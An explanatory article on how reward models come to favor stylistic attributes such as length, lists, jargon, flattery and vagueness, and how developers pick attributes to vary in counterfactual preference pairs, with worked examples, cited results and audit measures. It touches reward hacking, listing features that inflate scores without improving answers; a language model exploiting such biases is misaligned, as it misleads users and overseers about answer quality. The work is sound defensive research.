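# Choosing which stylistic attributes to vary in counterfactual preference data

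## Reward models, preference pairs and controlled rewrites

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores either to train a language model to write high-scoring responses or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses it has written. The first use is better known and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

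Reward models often give higher scores for stylistic attributes such as length, bullet points and agreement with the user. One remedy is to add training pairs in which the two responses differ in a single stylistic attribute, so that the reward model stops scoring on that attribute. It is hard to choose which attributes to vary, and understanding how the scores arise helps explain why.

### Learning scores from comparisons

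Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs rather than scores. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels come from human annotators or another AI model.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

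P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

An annotator compares two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Answer A reads "Regular exercise strengthens the heart, lowers blood pressure and improves sleep." Answer B reads "Exercise is good for the heart." The annotator picks A. If the half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5), about 0.82, to the annotator's choice. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of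 that probability, here 0.20. Had the annotator picked B, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. That factor is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the pairs the model gets wrong change the weights most.

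This loss does not record why A won. Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a number. The score can therefore depend on anything the language model represents about the text, including its length and layout.

### How length comes to earn score for itself

In many preference pairs, the more comprehensive answer is also the longer one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the preference for long answers may start with this correlation in the training data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already studied correlations between length and preference labels.

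Length is a spurious attribute when it predicts preference labels in the data but does not itself make a response better. The term is a little harsh because, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, spurious attributes are partly informative about quality, which is why a reward model picks them up. They also note that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so a spurious attribute can look just like a relevant one.

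*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the mechanism, through a mathematical analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The analysis assumes that the implicit score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so training amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser. The same algebra holds for a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum. The paper finds two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. Winners may have more of it on average ("mean bias"), or differences in it may correlate with differences in quality, so that it takes on some of the weight that belongs to quality.

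A small case shows how these combine. Let there be two features, quality and length, each scaled so that its mean squared difference within pairs is 1, and let the average product of the two differences be 0.5. Say that winners lead on quality by 0.2 on average. Close to the start of training, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, the two weights settle where

w(quality) + 0.5 · w(length) = 2 × 0.2

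0.5 · w(quality) + w(length) = 2 × (average length lead of winners)

If winners lead on length by 0.15, the weights are about 0.33 for quality and 0.13 for length, so the model gives higher scores for length itself. If they lead by 0.10, the weight on length is exactly zero, because the link with quality accounts for the whole lead (half of 0.2). If they lead by 0.05, the weight on length is negative.

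So correlation with good answers is not quite enough for a reward model to give length its own weight. Moya and colleagues say their theorem holds "generically", which allows for exceptions such as the middle case. Length gets its own weight when preferred answers are longer than rejected ones by more than measured quality explains. There are at least two likely reasons for this. Annotators may slightly favor long answers regardless of content, or the model may represent quality poorly and use length as a proxy for the part it misses.

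More data of the same kind does not help, because it has the same surplus. A forum post on the same research, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, describes a neural network that Moya and colleagues trained with DPO and then tested on data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was around 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. A neural reward model is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so the algebra is only a guide to what happens inside one, but this result is consistent with it.

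### Counterfactual pairs and the exercise answer

Ordinary preference data lack pairs in which length varies but quality does not. A counterfactual pair provides this by matching a response with a rewrite intended to differ in only one attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues use such pairs to measure bias because correlations in a dataset can conflate several features. For example, the longer answer may also have more jargon and more bullet points.

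In practice, a language model does the rewriting. To vary length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the response longer "but change *nothing* else". They then had GPT-4o shorten the long version, and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the long one with the original. GPT-4o produced both versions, which helps to cancel any quirks its rewriting adds.

Answer A above can serve as the base for four such rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the question, but the answers are illustrations.

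| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Base | Regular exercise strengthens the heart, lowers blood pressure and improves sleep. |
| Padded | Regular exercise, done week after week as a matter of routine, strengthens the heart. It also lowers blood pressure, which is to say that it brings blood pressure down, and on top of that it improves sleep. |
| List | Regular exercise: 1) strengthens the heart, 2) lowers blood pressure, 3) improves sleep. |
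| Hedged | Regular exercise may strengthen the heart, might lower blood pressure and could perhaps improve sleep. |
| Flattering | What a great question, and how wise of you to ask it! Regular exercise strengthens the heart, lowers blood pressure and improves sleep. |

The padded version lists the same three benefits as the base version but uses 37 words instead of 11. If a reward model scores the base version at 2.0 and the padded version at 2.6, the padding has raised the score by 0.6, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of about 0.65 that the padded version is preferred. Over many such pairs, auditors can count how often the padded version scores higher (the skew) and how often the model disagrees with the human majority (the miscalibration).

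The hedged version is a less clean case than the other three because hedging is partly style and partly content, and no rewrite can completely separate the two. "May strengthen the heart" is a weaker claim than "strengthens the heart", and for a well-established benefit the weaker claim is arguably a worse answer.

Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs built from such rewrites to a reward model's preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues start from existing preference pairs in which neither response shows the attribute. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to show it, and the new pair ranks the original chosen response above the rewrite. For the exercise question, answer A would stay the same, and answer B would become something like "Exercise is good for the heart, and where the heart is concerned, exercise is certainly a good thing." The developers then train the reward model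 further on pairs like this.

The new pair is built from a rewrite, but it is not a strict counterfactual pair, because answer A also names two benefits that answer B lacks. A reward model could rank the two answers correctly on quality alone. Training on the pair contributes most to the correction when the model scores the padded answer B too close to answer A, or above it.

An added pair may have a preference label, as here, or a tie label, which trains the model to score the two responses equally. The rewrite has to preserve content in both cases, because a padded version that drops a benefit would train the model on the missing benefit as well as on the padding.

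### Why the choice is unavoidable

When a model's score is a weighted sum of features, the score difference within a pair is the sum of each weight times the difference in that feature, so a feature that is the same on both sides drops out. The base and padded versions of the exercise answer contain no list and no flattery, so training on that pair does not directly change the weight for either. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact update from a tied pair for weighted-sum models under DPO. The update changes only the weights of features in which the two responses differ, and it is zero if the model already scores the responses equally. A tied pair that differs only in padding therefore has no effect on a model that is already indifferent to padding.

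The tie-training post fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on synthetic hotel recommendations. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to the convention center determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with the right answer in training. When the test reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64%. Adding ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised it to 87%, while adding the same number of ties that differed little in them raised it only to 77%. This 10-point gap is a fair measure of how much it matters what varies within the pairs, though even the weaker ties helped. The experiment used DPO on a synthetic task, so the result may not carry over to reward models that score prose.

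The qualifier "direct" matters because attributes correlate with one another and a neural network processes them with shared components, so a correction for length can also shift the reward for an attribute that nobody varied. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this shift can be for the worse.

Coverage is limited partly by the number of pairs each attribute requires. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 4,000 rewrites for five attributes: 1,000 each for length and vagueness, 750 each for list structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. Some rewrites are also discarded after checking. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly sampled 500 preference pairs for each bias and used GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected response. A judge then checked that only the rewritten response showed the bias and that the chosen response was still better. After this check and a length filter, 811, 775 and 528 pairs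 remained for the three reward models. The 528 pairs must cover at least two biases, and therefore come from at least 1,000 rewrites, so the filters must have removed at least 47% for the third model. Each remaining pair also adds to the computation needed for training.

The list of candidate attributes is open-ended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the spurious attributes of an answer as potentially high-dimensional and unknown. The exercise answer could also vary in its use of emojis, its reading level, its exclamation marks, the order in which it lists benefits, or whether it closes with an offer of further help.

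Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it is better not to start from a list of spurious attributes. They have a language model improve or degrade answers along quality attributes such as factuality, and train the reward model to score those differences. They also attach existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, since neither answer addresses the new question and their remaining differences should not affect the score. This method does not require anyone to name stylistic attributes, and the resulting reward model improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, by up to 5.4% over the baselines. The tie-training post similarly argues that an instruction such as "Change this response in lots of ways without changing its quality" would produce ties that differ in attributes nobody had thought of.

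These are serious alternatives, and they may be the only option for attributes that nobody has thought of. But a developer cannot tell from average benchmark accuracy which attributes the reward model has stopped rewarding. Undirected pairs also vary only in what the rewriting model, or the existing data, happens to vary. If GPT-4o rarely adds a hedge when told to change an answer in many ways, the pairs do little to directly correct the reward for hedging, and a developer worried about hedging still has to check whether the pairs differ in it.

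## Finding candidate attributes

Developers have found candidate attributes through their own reading, statistics on preference data and, most recently, automated experiments on a reward model. The attributes each method can find depend heavily on its inputs, including the kind of prompts, so the resulting lists overlap less than one might expect.

### Lists drawn up by hand

The simplest method is to list features that people have already noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five attributes (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) from features they describe as frequent in text written by language models. They could cite earlier work on length, lists and sycophancy, but for jargon and vagueness they offered conjectures about the training data. Technical terms may have been more common in preferred answers, and annotators may have penalized vague claims less because such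 claims are harder to prove wrong.

Reward models' preferences differed from people's most often on the two conjectured attributes, in over half of the pairs. A list limited to published biases would have left out both, so this method should include hunches too. It produces a name, a short description and an example rewrite for each attribute, which is enough to instruct a rewriting model. However, it misses attributes that nobody has noticed or that sound too silly to check.

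An older list started from the mistakes of automatic evaluators, which are language models that judge which of two responses is better. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) sorted these mistakes into types of bias for *OffsetBias*, a dataset meant to correct them. Every candidate found this way has already led an evaluator to a wrong verdict, which is a reason to consider it. But the method needs cases where the right verdict is known, and it misses any bias that those cases don't trigger.

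Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *OffsetBias* for a "concreteness bias", a preference for specific detail. They found nearly the opposite in reward models, a preference for vague answers. All four of their reward models had been trained on a data collection that includes *OffsetBias*, so correcting for one bias may have contributed to the other. That is only a guess, but it is a reason to record the direction of a bias along with its name.

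### Searching preference data

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model list candidate attributes, then check its proposals with statistics. They built the method for text classifiers, such as models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and then applied its first half to preference data.

A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether a response has more than a certain number of list items. Running this code on every example in the dataset takes little compute. A second language model tests whether the code matches the description and sends faulty code back for repair. The pipeline then merges patterns with similar descriptions that occur in largely the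 same examples.

The statistical test uses the odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 chosen responses contain a list, but 40 of 100 rejected ones do. The odds are 60 to 40 for chosen responses and 40 to 60 for rejected ones, so the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25. A pattern must have a large enough odds ratio in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tested, and again in a held-out part. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Repairs and merging reduced these to 172, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best after the test.

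They ran the same procedure on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. In the Focus subset, nine of the top ten patterns involved features other than specific words, mainly length and formatting, and were more common in rejected responses. Length also predicted the label in Ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0, although that subset is meant to be neutral. Other predictors were markdown headers in Factuality, a teacher-like opening line in Math and apologetic refusals in Safety. In the precise instruction-following subset, none of the 95 candidates passed.

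Ravuru and Srivastava describe these as known reward model biases that the method recovered, which somewhat overstates the result. The experiment used no reward model, and RewardBench 2 is a test set, so the results concern the labels of one benchmark. In the Focus subset, the correlation is even the opposite of the usual bias, so a reward model that favors long, heavily formatted answers would lose points there.

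Their own work on classifiers gives a good reason not to build an augmentation set from a correlation alone. In that work, they also edited each pattern out of the text and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of the ten patterns in the sentence-pair data, the language model BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. One of the three patterns that affected only BERT had an odds ratio of 8.05. Two models can thus learn different shortcuts from the same data, and one cannot tell from the data alone which shortcuts each model learned.

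The method is also limited to attributes that a line of code can express. For the exercise answer from earlier, code can count list markers or words such as "may" and "perhaps", but it can hardly detect whether the answer is vague. Within that limit, the method works better than counting words. On a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, its patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words most associated with the label were all insults and covered none of the identities.

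### Searching the reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, experiment directly on a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. They count an attribute A as a bias if it meets two conditions:

R(A) > 0, where R(A) is the average score with A minus the average score without it

J(A) < 0.5, where J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, and a tie counts as half

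The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. The search then goes as follows.

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging or medical advice, and language models expand each into many user prompts. Six open language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model receives several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that set the low-scoring answers apart. The researchers have reversed the scores, so these are really the high-scoring answers. The reversal steers the proposals toward features that look like flaws. The instructions do not mention reward model bias, because the language model might then just recite biases it had read about. After the removal of near-duplicates, 64 candidates remain for each topic.
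3. A rewriting model adds each candidate attribute to sampled answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model scores the answers before and after, and the judge compares them.
4. The program keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A), and a language model writes four variations of each. The variations go back to step 3. Five rounds test 320 candidates per topic and leave ten.
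5. The survivors face new prompts and rewrites by three models from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people would not find undesirable.

Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test on unseen prompts, and ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three rewriting models.

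| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, without a citation | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Opinions on politics | Opening line that promises objective analysis | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
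| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behavior | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
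| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

Only about three of the ten attributes are stylistic: the spacing, the parentheses and the opening line. The others add a claim or a piece of advice. Some of them may also be proxies for length. In several of the published examples, the rewriting model adds a sentence to a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." It was instructed to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it much longer. The reward model may therefore give a curt refusal a higher score after almost any addition.

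The second condition also screens out attributes that are useless but harmless. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with all three rewriting models, while the judge showed no preference at all, so Wang and colleagues do not count this as a bias. It still looks like a very good candidate for counterfactual augmentation, since a phrase that makes an answer neither better nor worse should not change the score.

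Triple spaces got onto the list by chance. A typo in one of the sampled answers led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score by 0.40. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing between words then raised the score by 0.91. The final variation, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs. The first two candidates could stay in despite their penalties because the filter on reward removes at most the lowest 40%. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the first step alone would have been very unlikely to propose them.

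The effect of triple spaces depends strongly on the topic. They clearly raised the score in eleven of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it in seven, with effects ranging from −3.68 for workplace emails to +2.37 for conspiracy beliefs. A developer who built pairs from workplace emails would therefore find no preference for triple spaces to correct.

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether the second step proposed them. It did, even when the planted signal was weak, but it worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share lacked it. Finding rare attributes depends on the later rounds of variation. With the same budget of 320 candidates, five rounds produced stronger and more varied biases than three rounds or one. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics yielded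 any results.

### From discovered behaviors to training pairs

Wang and colleagues stop at discovery, whereas *RewardExplainer* also produces a corrected reward model. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two responses that a reward model has ranked and name behaviors that might account for the ranking. It then tests whether adding each proposed behavior to the lower-scored response raises that response's score, and whether removing it from the higher-scored response lowers that one's score.

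For the paper's prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed behavior is to answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer later in the higher-scored response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The behavior passed, although the first edit also made a muddled answer more correct.

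Further training of the explainer uses behaviors that pass as good examples and those that fail as bad ones. After this training, 48% of the best explainer's proposals for one reward model, FsfairX, passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. An edit with no systematic effect would pass about a quarter of the time if the two score changes were independent and each was equally likely to go either way. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, so it matters whether a behavior recurs over many pairs.

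The researchers looked for suspect behaviors in 50 response pairs for each reward model. They kept a behavior only if it passed the test and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining behaviors. This produced six mechanisms for RM-Mistral-7B, which the paper illustrates with rewrites of the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

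| Mechanism | What the rewrite does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity padding | Adds text without substance | States the same estimate a second time |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats details the user gave | Recalls the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Scope broadening | Adds neighboring topics | Mentions precision and recall |
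| Assertive decisiveness | Uses firmer wording than the evidence warrants | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise ranges or caveats | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

The researchers then injected such behaviors into rejected responses, mixed the resulting pairs one to one with ordinary preference data, and trained each reward model further on the mixture. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of data, all of it ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, while JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives three percentage accuracies, for the original model, the control, and the model trained on targeted pairs.

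| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted pairs beat the control on both bias benchmarks for all three models, but on RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of each model's gain. For the Skywork model, which was the strongest at the start, the targeted pairs added only 0.4 points on RewardHackBench and 0.3 on JudgeBiasBench.

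Oddly, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary data in RewardHackBench's style category for any of the three models. RM-Mistral gained most over the control on sycophancy, off-topic answers and broken reasoning. Perhaps the pairs work partly by teaching the model to attend to substance in general, and not only by removing six particular habits. The experiment also has no control with hand-picked attributes, so it does not show that automatic discovery produces a better augmentation set than a list of familiar attributes.

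### Which attributes recur

Length appears on Bharadwaj and colleagues' hand-made list, among the patterns in RewardBench 2 and, as padding, among the six mechanisms. It is missing from Wang and colleagues' ten biases, but they instructed their rewriting models to hold length constant, so their search was not designed to find it. Formatting also recurs, as lists, headers and odd spacing. Technical or polished wording appears on the hand-made list and among the six mechanisms. Agreement with the user appears on the hand-made list and, as praise for vigilance, among Wang and colleagues' ten biases.

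This recurrence would be stronger evidence if the four lists were independent. The explainer in *RewardExplainer* was trained partly on pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built. The instructions for producing its first training labels also included unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and all three reappear among the six mechanisms. Wang and colleagues took more care to keep known biases out of the instructions, and their list is the strangest of the four.

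Refusal phrasing stands out only in the RewardBench 2 patterns, probably because of the prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues filtered offensive questions out of the set they used for length, lists and jargon, so refusals were probably rare. Wang and colleagues included requests for help with unethical behavior, and many of the sampled answers were refusals. Their search found things to add to a refusal, but no particular way of refusing. A developer who cares about refusals needs to include prompts that provoke them in the search, and to sample refusals worded in different ways.

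### Broad and narrow labels

*RewardExplainer* argues that its mechanisms are more useful than coarse attributes such as length or confidence because they are more concrete and have a direction. For example, its list includes assertive decisiveness and quantified uncertainty, which are opposite directions of "confidence", and the reward model appears to favor both.

Suppose firm wording adds 0.4 to a reward model's score and a precise statement of uncertainty also adds 0.4. A rewrite for "more confidence" might make the wording firmer and delete the uncertainty range. The two effects would cancel, and an audit would find no bias. Training on such pairs would not help either, because "confidence" does not match the features that raise the score. "Formatting" has the same problem, since Wang and colleagues found that their reward model favors bold text and penalizes emojis.

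Narrow labels avoid this, but the list of them has no natural end. A list that includes triple spaces could also include double spaces, spaces before commas and blank lines between sentences. The search also drifts toward extreme forms, because a judge rejects triple spaces more reliably than slightly uneven spacing. *RewardExplainer* used 500 rewrites per behavior. At that rate, the ten biases in the table would take 5,000 rewrites, and all ten biases come from one reward model and five topics.

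A narrow label can also describe only part of a broader attribute, as Wang and colleagues point out. After the search found unsourced quotations from officials, they wrote a broader attribute by hand that covered any specific and subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the result in only 16% of pairs. Correcting only for quotations would have missed most of the problem.

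To choose how broad an attribute should be, a developer can start from the narrow attributes that a search produces, write a broader description that covers several of them, and test it with its own rewrites. If the broader attribute also raises the score, and the narrow ones under it all move the score in the same direction, the broader label requires fewer pairs and probably covers variants that nobody has listed. If the narrow ones move the score in different directions, as bold text and emojis do, the broad label hides the bias and the developer should split it. The developer should also split labels such as "confidence", whose narrow forms are opposites that both raise the score.

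## Auditing the preference data and the reward model

A search can turn up far more candidate attributes than a developer has the resources to vary. An attribute is worth varying if the reward model favors it more than it should. Developers can check this with three measurements, though any of them can mislead on its own. They can count how often preferred responses in the training data have the attribute, measure how the reward model's score changes when a rewrite adds it, and ask people to judge the same rewrites.

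### Counting labels in the preference data

The count uses only pairs where one response has the attribute and the other lacks it. If annotators chose the response with the attribute about half the time, the attribute does not predict the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data for the four reward models they audited. GPT-4o labeled each response for features such as lists and jargon. Structured responses won 65.5% of the pairs that differed in structure, and responses with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon.

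A reward model could therefore lower its training loss by favoring lists, but this does not show that annotators liked them. Suppose that 100 pairs have a list in only one response, and that the response with the list is the longer one in 90 of them. Suppose also that annotators ignore lists and pick the longer response 70% of the time. The response with the list then wins 63 of the 90 pairs where it is longer and 3 of the 10 where it is shorter, for a total of 66 out of 100, almost exactly the published figure.

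Splitting these pairs by length would expose the problem, because the response with the list wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 30% when it is shorter. But only ten of the 100 pairs separate the two attributes, and pairs can be split only by attributes that someone has labeled. As with BERT and RoBERTa, finding out what a particular model learned from the data requires testing the model itself.

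### Rewriting twice

Average scores on existing responses mix attributes in the same way as labels, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues point out in *RATE* (2024).

The quantity an auditor wants is the average treatment effect, a standard measure in causal inference:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here x is the prompt, R is the reward model's score, y(1) and y(0) are versions of one response with and without the attribute, and E is the average over prompts and responses. A language model can write the missing version, but it usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, regardless of the instructions.

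RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, is the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for length. For a response that lacks the attribute, the general procedure is:

1. A language model rewrites the response to add the attribute, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result to remove the attribute again.
3. The auditor subtracts the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first, and leaves the original out of the comparison.

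If a response already has the attribute, the language model removes it and then restores it. The auditor always subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it, then averages the differences over all responses. Because the model has rewritten both texts in each comparison, both have corrected typos.

Reber and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with an attribute that should not affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. RATE instead compares the first rewrite with a second one that starts with a vowel again. The second rewrite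 also scored −5.6, so RATE gives the correct estimate of zero. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the estimates from existing responses and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that they change the score by the same amount in either case. Typo correction plausibly meets both assumptions. Length is less likely to, because language models tend to add content when they lengthen an answer and cut it when they shorten one. In a sample from Bharadwaj and colleagues for the exercise question, the long version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. Rewriting twice does not cancel these additions if the shorter version loses them again. A measured preference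 for length may therefore be partly a preference for detail or technical terms, and auditors need to read a sample of their pairs to find out.

On several high-ranking reward models, comparisons of existing responses gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model from *OffsetBias*, which was designed to remove several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that the new model improved less on length than it first appears, and that it may have started to penalize complexity. An auditor who relied on existing responses could therefore overestimate both the original bias and how much the new model reduced it.

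### Counting pairs or averaging scores

An auditor can compute the skew, which is the share of pairs where the version with the attribute scores higher, or average the score differences, as Reber and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do. The two measures can give conflicting results. If a list raises the score by 0.1 in each of nine pairs and lowers it by 3.0 in the tenth, the skew is 90% but the average change is −0.21.

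Skew ignores the size of the differences, and size probably matters when developers train a language model to raise its reward score. The average captures size, but it is in the reward model's own units, so a reward model whose scores are all twice as large will seem to have twice the bias. Reber and colleagues therefore standardize the differences before comparing reward models. Skew and the average come from the same scores, so there is little reason to report only one.

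Both numbers also depend on the prompts, for common attributes as well as for oddities such as triple spaces. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of list formatting on Skywork-V2-8B with 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and found an average change of 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the change was 2.30, with a margin of 0.28. An audit that used only the broad mixture would have missed this effect. They used three rewriting models instead of a double rewrite, which reduces the influence of one model's quirks but not of quirks that all three share.

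### Comparing the model with people

A reward model may favor an attribute because the attribute makes answers better. To check this, auditors show people the same pairs. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the version with more of the attribute higher and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges prefer that version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

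human baseline = (1/N) · Σ hᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Miscalibration can be high even when the skew equals the human baseline. Suppose that in 10 pairs the model scores the rewrite with more of the attribute higher in 6, people prefer it in 6, and the two agree on it in 4 of those. The skew and the human baseline are both 60%, but the miscalibration is 40%, because only the model favors that rewrite in 2 pairs and only people do in another 2.

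This model scores the rewrite higher about as often as people prefer it, but often on the wrong pairs. Lowering its reward for the attribute would not help, because if it never scored the rewrite higher, it would mismatch people's preferences on 6 pairs instead of 4. So the gap between skew and human baseline indicates whether the overall reward for an attribute is too high or too low, while miscalibration also includes errors that cancel out in that gap.

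Miscalibration is easier to interpret when compared with the value expected if the model and people chose independently. If each preferred the rewrite in 60% of pairs, they would disagree in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs. The 40% in the example is only slightly better.

### Five attributes, four reward models and three evaluators

Bharadwaj and colleagues made all three measurements for their five attributes. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The audit also included three language models as evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which read both responses and picked the better one or marked a tie.

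Each attribute had 100 queries. For length, lists and jargon, these came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language technology research and generated 22 more. GPT-4o answered every query and then rewrote each answer twice, following RATE. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used.

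The table gives results averaged over all four reward models. Usable pairs exclude pairs where the judges voted for a tie or split completely. The bound on miscalibration for length follows from the published average of 39.4% over the five attributes, and the number of unanimous votes follows from the published agreement rates.

| Attribute | Usable pairs | Skew | Human baseline | Miscalibration | Unanimous votes |
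| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | 95 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 40 |
| Length | 89 | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 14 |
| Jargon | 91 | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 29 |
| Vagueness | 98 | about 61% | much lower than skew | over 50% | 56 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | lower than baseline | higher than skew | 40.6% | 19 |

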